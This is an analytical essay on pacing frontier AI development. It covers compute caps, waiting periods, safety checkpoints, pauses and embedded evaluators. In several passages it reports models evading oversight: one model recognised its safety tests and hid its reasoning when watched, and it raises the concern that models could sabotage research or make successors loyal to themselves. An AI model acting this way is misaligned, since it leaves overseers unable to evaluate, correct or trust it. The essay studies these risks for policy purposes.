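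Sandberg replies that people often disagree about what a technology will do but agree more about what would make it safer. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) presents the approach as one way to generate options, alongside broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), concludes that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing. The approach is most convincing for specific dangers from AI, where the protection has an obvious purpose. For instance, better screening of DNA orders would make it harder to misuse a model that can help design a virus.

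### Would general agents win anyway?

All the alternatives to AGI face the objection that general, autonomous systems may work better. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn tools into agents because an agent does not have to wait for a person to approve each step, and because a system learns more from experiments and calculations when it can choose them itself.

Results in competition mathematics give some support to the view that general systems overtake specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised programs on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42 and took up to three days on some problems. A year later a version of the company's general Gemini model scored 35 within the competition's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Business Standard reports a similar result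 in physics and chemistry, where Claude Mythos 5, a general model, designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks. Some of its designs were at least ten times as good as published ones.

But being general is different from being autonomous. Mythos proposed a circuit, an automatic evaluator graded it, and Mythos tried again, with no person needed between rounds. The only permission it needed was to submit designs. A general agent can also use a specialised program such as AlphaFold as a tool, so customers don't always have to choose between the two.

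Agents may also look cheaper than they are. Suppose a job costs $10 with an agent and $50 with a person using a narrower tool. The agent saves $40 a job, but if it causes more than one $1 million accident in every 25,000 jobs, society would be better off with the person and the tool. A company will still prefer the agent unless it has to pay for the accidents.

A good test would give the same jobs and budget to a person with a specialised tool, to a person who approves each step of a general model's work, and to a general agent working alone. The costs should include supervision and accidents, and the researchers should publish their predictions in advance. They would have to repeat the test each year in several fields, including research and defence, to see whether any gap was growing. If the agent won only when the cost of its accidents was left out, liability laws could make the alternatives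 competitive. If it won by a factor of ten with that cost included, subsidies would not be enough, and anyone who wanted a different kind of AI would need enforceable limits on agents.

Current sales figures can't settle the question, because investors have put far more money into general models than into the alternatives. OpenAI's agents still need help with longer research tasks, which favours the second arrangement, general models with human approval, but that evidence could be out of date within a year.

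### Who may set the goal

The companies with the most computing power now have the most influence over the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even leading universities have only a fraction of those companies' resources. Companies understand their own models best, and their customers can reject a product they don't like. But customers have little reason to consider harm to other people, and they can't refuse a system they never hear about.

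Oldenburg and Papyshev find that people's hopes for AI affect their views about who should be in charge. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants growth and abundance, trusts entrepreneurs and describes markets as "a discovery machine". The Distributed AI Research Institute wants the communities that a technology affects to lead its development. People who fear extinction often want experts and international institutions to take control. Experts are probably the best judges of whether a test measures what it is meant to, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

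Governments can bind every company in their territory, which none of the others can do. In his November essay, Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times. That power would let the government reject a company's choice without having to choose the company's goal. Research funders have less influence. They can pay for medical tools or safety research that companies neglect, but can't outspend the companies.

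#### What researchers and the public want

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Researchers therefore did not agree on wanting to slow down, even on the assumption that their rivals would slow down too.

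The American public seems much more cautious. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities. Only 9% preferred to develop capabilities as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

The Gallup and AI Impacts surveys are hard to compare because only Gallup described what people would get in exchange for going slower. A researcher could have chosen "faster" in one survey and "keep the rules" in the other without contradiction. Both surveys also came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so opinions may have changed.

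The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political strategist Steve Bannon.

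The institute published its own poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so the answer options it chose deserve some suspicion, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much support would count as strong. A consensus on the safety of a system that nobody has built may also be impossible. Supporters could reply that engineers often gather evidence of safety by testing smaller systems and predicting how the next one will behave before they build it. A legislature could define the conditions more exactly by appointing a scientific panel, requiring a two-thirds majority and then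 holding its own vote. This process would be slow, but supporters of the statement would probably consider that an advantage.

Dividing the decision among several groups makes sense. Researchers can design the measure and companies can choose the method, but a legislature should set the limits on risks that everyone has to bear. Patients, workers or other intended beneficiaries should be able to object that a goal does not serve them. People may still disagree, but they would know whom to persuade.

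### A form for writing the goal down

A written goal should state its purpose, who should benefit, how people will measure success, and by what date they expect it. It should also set a limit developers may not exceed, state what would make them stop, and name who may change any of these terms.

The table applies this form to AGI, using what OpenAI has published, and to a medical aim, which is the author's illustration with invented dates and limits. The medical aim concerns pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late to cure. People over 50 who have just developed diabetes have a higher risk of this cancer than others their age.

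| Part | "Build AGI" | Medical aim (author's illustration) | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Fewer deaths from pancreatic cancer through earlier detection | Use the hope of a cure to justify a more capable general model |
| Beneficiary | All of humanity | People over 50 with newly diagnosed diabetes | Recruit the healthiest patients, or claim that anything profitable benefits humanity |
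| Measure | Better than people at most economically valuable work, with no agreed test | Deaths from pancreatic cancer in a randomised trial | Report survival times instead of deaths, or choose which work counts as valuable |
| Date | None for AGI, March 2028 for an automated researcher | First results in 2031, final results in 2035 | Announce early results from the best hospital, or redefine "researcher" |
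| Ceiling | None in OpenAI's charter | Reads scans and records, orders no treatment, and uses no model more capable than those on sale in January 2027 | Describe a new model as an update |
| Condition for stopping | A safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI first | Needless operations outnumber the deaths prevented | Decide that no rival qualifies, or record needless operations as precautions |
| Who may change it | OpenAI | The health regulator, after public notice | Make many small changes that nobody notices |

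Five-year survival looks like a reasonable measure, but it can mislead. Suppose a woman will die of cancer in 2034 whatever her doctors do. If they diagnose it from her symptoms in 2033, she survives one year after diagnosis, but if an AI system finds it on a scan in 2028, she survives six. A programme that counted five-year survivors would count the earlier diagnosis as a success, although she lived no longer. Comparing deaths between people randomly offered the scan and people not offered it avoids this problem.

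The developers should also set the stopping condition before they know the results. Suppose 10,000 people have the scan and 1% of them have cancer. If the system finds 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, it will find 90 cancers and cause 495 false alarms. Most of the people wrongly flagged would need only further tests, but some might have a dangerous, unnecessary operation. A company that had already worked on the system for five years would be tempted to accept this.

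OpenAI's charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI has never publicly acted on this promise, although Anthropic has had the better model at times. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI.

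The ceiling affects the pace of development most. Without one, the medical team could argue that a more capable general model would find more cancers, and a modest aim would become another reason to advance the frontier. Because the ceiling includes a date, it doesn't rise whenever a company releases a new model. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people would add a ceiling to the AGI column, if someone could measure that gap.

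An outside judge helps only if the goal is clear. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any OpenAI claim to have reached AGI. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring success too early, but it could not make the companies choose a definition that served anyone but themselves. For the medical aim, the regulator could publish the original version alongside every later one, give a reason for each change, and bar anyone who would profit from a change from voting on it.

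## Choosing a way to set the speed

A limit on what developers may build does not determine how quickly they may approach it. Both companies that called for limits on 30 November 2026 also proposed ways to control the speed of development. Amodei outlined a law that included risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier development. OpenAI wanted developers to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of several capability thresholds. People outside the companies have suggested caps on computing power and a full pause. Some of these measures would delay development much longer than others.

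### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. He suggests an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait stops each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next and gives people time to study it. The company can still sell the model during the wait, so the rule costs it fairly little.

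Waiting to use a new model usually delays research by much less than the length of the wait, because research continues with older models. Suppose each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast. A company that waits 60 days before using a new model does work in that time that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. Over five generations of models, it loses 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses 2.8 days per generation and 14 days in total.

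Lifland gets similar results from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The second milestone is probably delayed more because developers have to build more generations of models to reach it.

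These are the middle values of wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. That is generous to the rule, because Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make a model 63% better through ten updates of 5% each, and no single update might be considered significant.

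The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a similar conclusion by Garicano and Imas, who think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, a waiting period would cause less delay than Lifland expects. For example, if a new model made research only 5% faster, a 60-day wait would delay each generation by three days. A sceptic about recursive self-improvement therefore has little reason to oppose the rule, since it slows development most when AI greatly speeds up AI research.

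Lifland and his colleagues want much stronger measures, so low estimates for mild ones suit their argument. But they praise the 14-day period as useful practice and recommend making the legal period longer. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would reverse the present order. The rule would also postpone the time when a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

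Someone has to decide what counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks outside auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop any exemption for safety work if companies abused the exemption.

### Delaying a training run or a release

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland used a model to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Both could be right, because a company that waits six weeks may lose customers and still give everyone else almost no extra time to prepare.

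The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers still have the help of its existing models and can keep improving their algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. In the meantime, the company can use the chips for experiments. It loses six weeks of the new model's help, but in the example above that sets research back only about eight days, before subtracting these gains.

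| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

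The comparison is a little unfair because the pretraining delay happens once, while the waiting periods apply to every new AI model. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

Anthropic wanted the delay for security and alignment work, so its value doesn't depend only on its length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but a single serious issue can be enough to allow a theft.

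Delaying a release does not change the pace of development, and it widens the gap between the AI a company uses and the AI the public knows about.

### Caps on research compute

A government could instead limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The company would keep most of its income, and customers might get cheaper or faster service.

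A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the published work did not speed up capabilities too much.

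Even honest safety research would help capabilities to some extent. The project assumes that it would help as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capabilities. To see why this matters, suppose a company now spends 60% of its compute on capabilities. Cutting that to 5% is a twelvefold reduction. With the exponent of 0.45 that Greenblatt uses for research compute, software would improve at

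12^(−0.45) ≈ 33%

of its former speed. If the safety work adds the equivalent of another 5%, the reduction is only sixfold, and software improves at 45% of its former speed. The total slowdown would be greater in both cases, because the company would also have less compute for training.

A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute weakens as the company buys more chips. If a company cut its research compute sixfold but its total compute kept growing fivefold a year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 13 months. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap. To make the slowdown last, a government would have to lower the percentage or set the cap in absolute terms. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the percentages after measuring AI capabilities on a scale such as Epoch AI's index.

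80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) compares a cap on compute to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. The comparison fits a cap on the size of training runs better than a cap on research compute, because the experiments that lead to more efficient algorithms also need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends so closely on compute that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. It applies this assumption to OpenAI's projections of its future compute and finds that models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The assumption is probably too strong, since taken literally it implies that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, even if AI models were finding better algorithms.

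Companies could also get around a cap by generating training data before it took effect, or by selling model access to another firm and buying back the data that firm produced. The AI Futures Project would forbid them from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Without rules like these, companies could use much of the 70% reserved for customers for research.

### Safety checkpoints

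80,000 Hours likens the main alternative, a checkpoint system, to the construction of a skyscraper. Builders work at their own pace, but they have to prove that the building is safe before they add more floors. Similarly, AI developers could go as fast as they liked until a model reached a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to shut down a power grid. They would then have to stop until they could show that their safeguards were adequate.

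The idea is older than the recent calls for pacing. *RSPs are pauses done right* supported company policies like Anthropic's because they apply only when there is a specific risk, and because governments can regulate more easily once most companies have accepted a standard. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described these policies as early products that companies should release, test and revise. That is sensible for a method nobody has tried, but a company can also revise its policy when following it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

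Amodei and OpenAI both want a common version, and Amodei would let the government enforce it. IFP would set thresholds for the automation of AI research in particular. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety, to protecting society, or to new uses for existing AI.

A checkpoint is only as reliable as its tests. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Checkpoints also come late, since a model that fails one already exists and someone could steal it.

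The AI Futures Project's version would have outside assessors estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. One of its examples is a limit of about 1% per company per month. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would have a combined chance of disaster of

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

The project calls the limit enormously high and contrasts it with US aircraft rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It still proposed the limit because it thought the risk without regulation might be 75%. The example shows that a monthly limit can offer little reassurance unless the number of companies and months is also limited.

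### Caps or checkpoints

In August the AI Futures Project thought well-run checkpoints would be better than caps on compute. A fixed cap provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project wanted more time later, when AI would be more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Checkpoints also allow a more precise response. If researchers catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, they should withdraw that model, and slowing the whole company may not be enough. Checkpoints would also give a company a reason to choose a safer design that needs more computing power.

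By December the project preferred caps, at least for now. Its later post on the subject is called *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Lifland says disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

The August proposal had already warned that there might not be enough competent assessors to run checkpoints, that companies would press assessors for favourable results, and that a government could use vague judgments about risk to punish a company it disliked. A cap on compute applies to every company equally, and an auditor can check it without deciding whether a model is trustworthy.

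The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can judge a safety case well enough. The tests of Astra suggest that nobody can yet for the most capable models, which favours caps as the main control on speed. But a cap does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Lifland supports also giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks they create for others. Using both makes sense, as long as nobody raises the cap just because a model has passed a test it might have recognised.

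### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity score

OpenAI's first principle is that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of people. NDTV Profit quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures improve "and as human capabilities grow". He calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. The company wants to use perplexity and other tests to set the thresholds.

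A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To find its log-perplexity, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over a large text. A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published scores on the company's internal code. The last column below converts them into an equivalent probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

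| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first score that none of them will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He fears that AI could produce many rapid improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it helps with safety. The limit would still apply if AI did all the research, because it restricts the result rather than the method.

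He admits that the score has four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture improvements made after pretraining, including the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is unpredictable.

The unknown minimum matters for anyone who sets a series of limits. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third, even though the drop in score is smaller. If the minimum is 0.3, the two steps remove about 12% and 13%. A regulator who spaced the limits evenly could therefore allow much bigger jumps in capability than she intended.

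Scores can be compared in special cases. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft scored 0.819 with one of its own models, using OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text into tokens. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts.

The proposal is far from a rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki suggested no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. The score also can't show how far AI is ahead of people, since a good programmer may be terrible at guessing the next token in a file. It could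 be used to limit the growth of pretraining, but OpenAI would need a different measure for its first principle.

### A full pause

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a pause almost immediately by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Existing models could stay on. The project treats this as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and admits that companies could still prepare training data in advance and find cheaper ways to run their models.

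*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international pause, in which the United States and China cooperate to stop frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. The same article accepts that existing models could support years of innovation and economic growth, so a pause might do less harm than people assume. Lifland also recommends "Plan S", under which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the size of training runs and forbid research towards superintelligence.

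A pause is the simplest measure to explain, but it is hard to time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early uses up patience and stops people from learning when the critical period will arrive. felipecalerof prefers measures a government can adjust, such as a rising cap or a tax with a variable rate. Lifland would reply that a government that waits for the critical period may notice it too late. A cap that starts early and rises slowly would partly satisfy both.

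### Who pays for the delay

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They want any policy to restrict only development that could cause serious and irreversible damage, not the spread of existing AI. They also want it to do little harm if the danger proves small, and to avoid punishing careful developers or creating a regulator likely to be misused.

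Delaying releases does badly by these standards because it keeps useful models from customers without slowing research. A company that postpones training when its less careful rivals do not bears a burden that they escape. A compulsory waiting period does well, since it applies to everyone and has little effect if AI contributes little to research. Caps on compute protect existing services, but they would also slow research into harmless uses of better models, such as medicine.

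The last standard is the hardest to meet. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules to suit themselves. These objections support simple rules more than they support having none, because officials who enforce a fixed number of days or chips have less room to favour anyone.

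### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from during a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run operations better and to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. He also says the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

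The weakness of his argument is that it can always justify waiting. Someone in 2029 could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach researchers anything important, just as he says about those of 2023. To show that today's models are different, researchers would need evidence that what they learn from them still holds for later ones. They could test this by developing a safety method on an older model and checking whether it works on a newer one.

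A bigger problem is how little time the waiting period would gain. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on Lifland's estimates a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add two months to the time before AI fully automates its own development. Most of an extra year would have to come from much longer waiting periods or from blocking models at thresholds. A government that accepts Amodei's goal should therefore not rely on this waiting period alone.

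Postponing a model helps safety research more if the company also shifts resources to it. If the company keeps its researchers on capabilities, safety research gains only the length of the delay, but moving a quarter of the company's compute to safety, for example, also lets safety researchers do more each month. The proposals from the AI Futures Project and IFP both include such a shift, which a waiting period alone does not require.

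### Would unused compute cause a jump?

A common objection to slowing down is that chips and ideas would pile up in the meantime. When the restrictions ended, companies could use them all at once, and AI might improve more suddenly and dangerously than if nobody had slowed down. People call this stored potential an *overhang*.

Suppose all frontier training stops for two years, but companies keep buying chips, so that the compute available for training still grows fivefold a year. At the end they have 25 times as much as before. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, using all the new chips at once produces

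log 25 / log 15 ≈ 1.19 years

of normal progress in a single step. The two-year pause would then delay later models by only about ten months. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year during the pause, the jump would cancel the whole delay. People would still have had two more years to prepare, but they would then face a much larger change at once.

The example is close to a worst case, because companies might buy far fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models. The drop would be smaller under a rule that let companies serve customers freely, since they would still have a reason to expand. Letting them do so makes a slowdown affordable, but it also makes the overhang larger.

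AI Impacts looked for earlier technologies that jumped ahead in this way after a pause and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because few technologies have stopped while the things they depended on kept improving quickly.

The recent history of AI offers a partial precedent. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the potential that had built up before ChatGPT. Factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and there was a vast amount of digital text to train on. The world's supply of AI computing power has since grown about a thousandfold from its level at the start of 2022. This growth was extremely fast, but it was spread over more than four years, at roughly fivefold a year. Manufacturers needed time to turn spare capacity into AI chips and data centres, whereas after a pause the data centres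 might already exist.

The overhang is a strong objection to ending a slowdown abruptly, but a much weaker objection to the slowdown itself. In the example, a government could let companies use their new chips gradually. If the permitted training compute rose tenfold a year from its old level while the supply grew fivefold a year, permitted compute would double relative to supply each year. Companies would then need about 4.6 years to use up the 25-fold backlog (2^4.6 ≈ 25). Companies will press hardest for a faster schedule when the pause is about to end, so the government should set the schedule before the pause begins.

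## Checking and enforcing a chosen speed

A company that promises to wait 60 days before using a new model in its research could break the promise on the second day without anyone outside noticing. People can rely on a chosen speed only if someone can check whether companies keep to it and penalise those that don't.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the easiest thing to observe. Researchers can estimate their capacity from satellite photographs, building permits and power connections, and chip makers report their sales. Outsiders cannot see the work inside, so they could check a limit on building data centres but not a limit on the share of chips a company uses for research.

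Counting public releases can miss models that a company has already trained, because a release can come long after training. When METR reported on Anthropic in November, it identified three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

Statements to investors are more trustworthy than blog posts, but they can still be vague. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, was vague about the length of the company's delay. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so it has no prospectus.

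Employees would often know if their company broke its promise, but they may be afraid to say so. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack, saying they had shared information inappropriately with outside collaborators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, worries that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from talking. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make employees a better source of information about whether companies keep their promises.

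Outsiders can't tell a delayed training run from a normal gap unless they know the original schedule, as with Anthropic's next model. A company could easily solve this by giving its schedule to an outside body before it decides on any delay. The purpose of research is harder to check. A project that helps a model notice its own mistakes may make it both safer and better at programming. Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could decide which work counts as safety research during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say whether anyone checks the waiting period or logs the jobs that used the new model.

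### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside expert who has employee-like access to an AI company and checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks, and called it the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of AI development.

Bank supervisors have legal powers, and banks can't choose who supervises them, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators see. But even legal powers don't help if supervisors don't use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

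On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators desks, access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Altman promised to match this. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

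The table shows the main arrangements that followed.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff only |
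| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mainly that one run |
| OpenAI | Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI sets tighter terms for Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará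 investigadores externos* (2026).

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages or speak freely to anyone but approved staff. Above all, none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He later made a milder form of the complaint about both companies, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI replied in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

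If OpenAI promised next month to hold its research to some speed, none of its current evaluators would have the job of checking whether it did. For pacing, that matters more than access to Slack. METR could come closer to checking such a promise at Anthropic, because it is allowed to examine the company's practices. But an evaluator who can't see model architectures may misjudge what a research project is for, since improving the architecture is one way to make models more capable.

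In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier company. They can't read everything, but checking a random sample may be enough. Suppose Anthropic runs 10,000 research jobs during a waiting period and 50 of them break the rule. Evaluators who check 200 jobs at random have about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and checking 600 raises the chance to about 95%. This works only if they have a complete log and can recognise a violation. They should also check every very large job, because a company could break the rule with just one.

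Evaluators have been willing to disagree with the companies that give them access. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research and found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. But evaluators can only publish their findings, so someone else has to make the company act on them.

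### Agreements between companies

Martin thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. The obvious assurance is a contract between them, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering their benefits, and an agreement to postpone better models could look very similar to those.

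Good intentions may not be a defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not overrule it.

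Companies can still slow down independently, develop common safety tests, or jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Agreements that fix a joint timetable or a maximum capability carry more antitrust risk, which is presumably why Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Executives who cite antitrust as a reason not to slow down have a point about joint agreements, but antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own.

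Congress could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. Companies could use the exemption to divide up customers or keep a newcomer out, so a reasonable exemption would cover only the growth of frontier capabilities, require companies to publish their agreement, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that it gives no clear instructions for conducting these assessments. The Accord is voluntary, and because it concerns safety controls, a company could comply while developing AI at any speed.

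The Accord may even have made it easier to forget a stronger promise, Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it described them as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, but he noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

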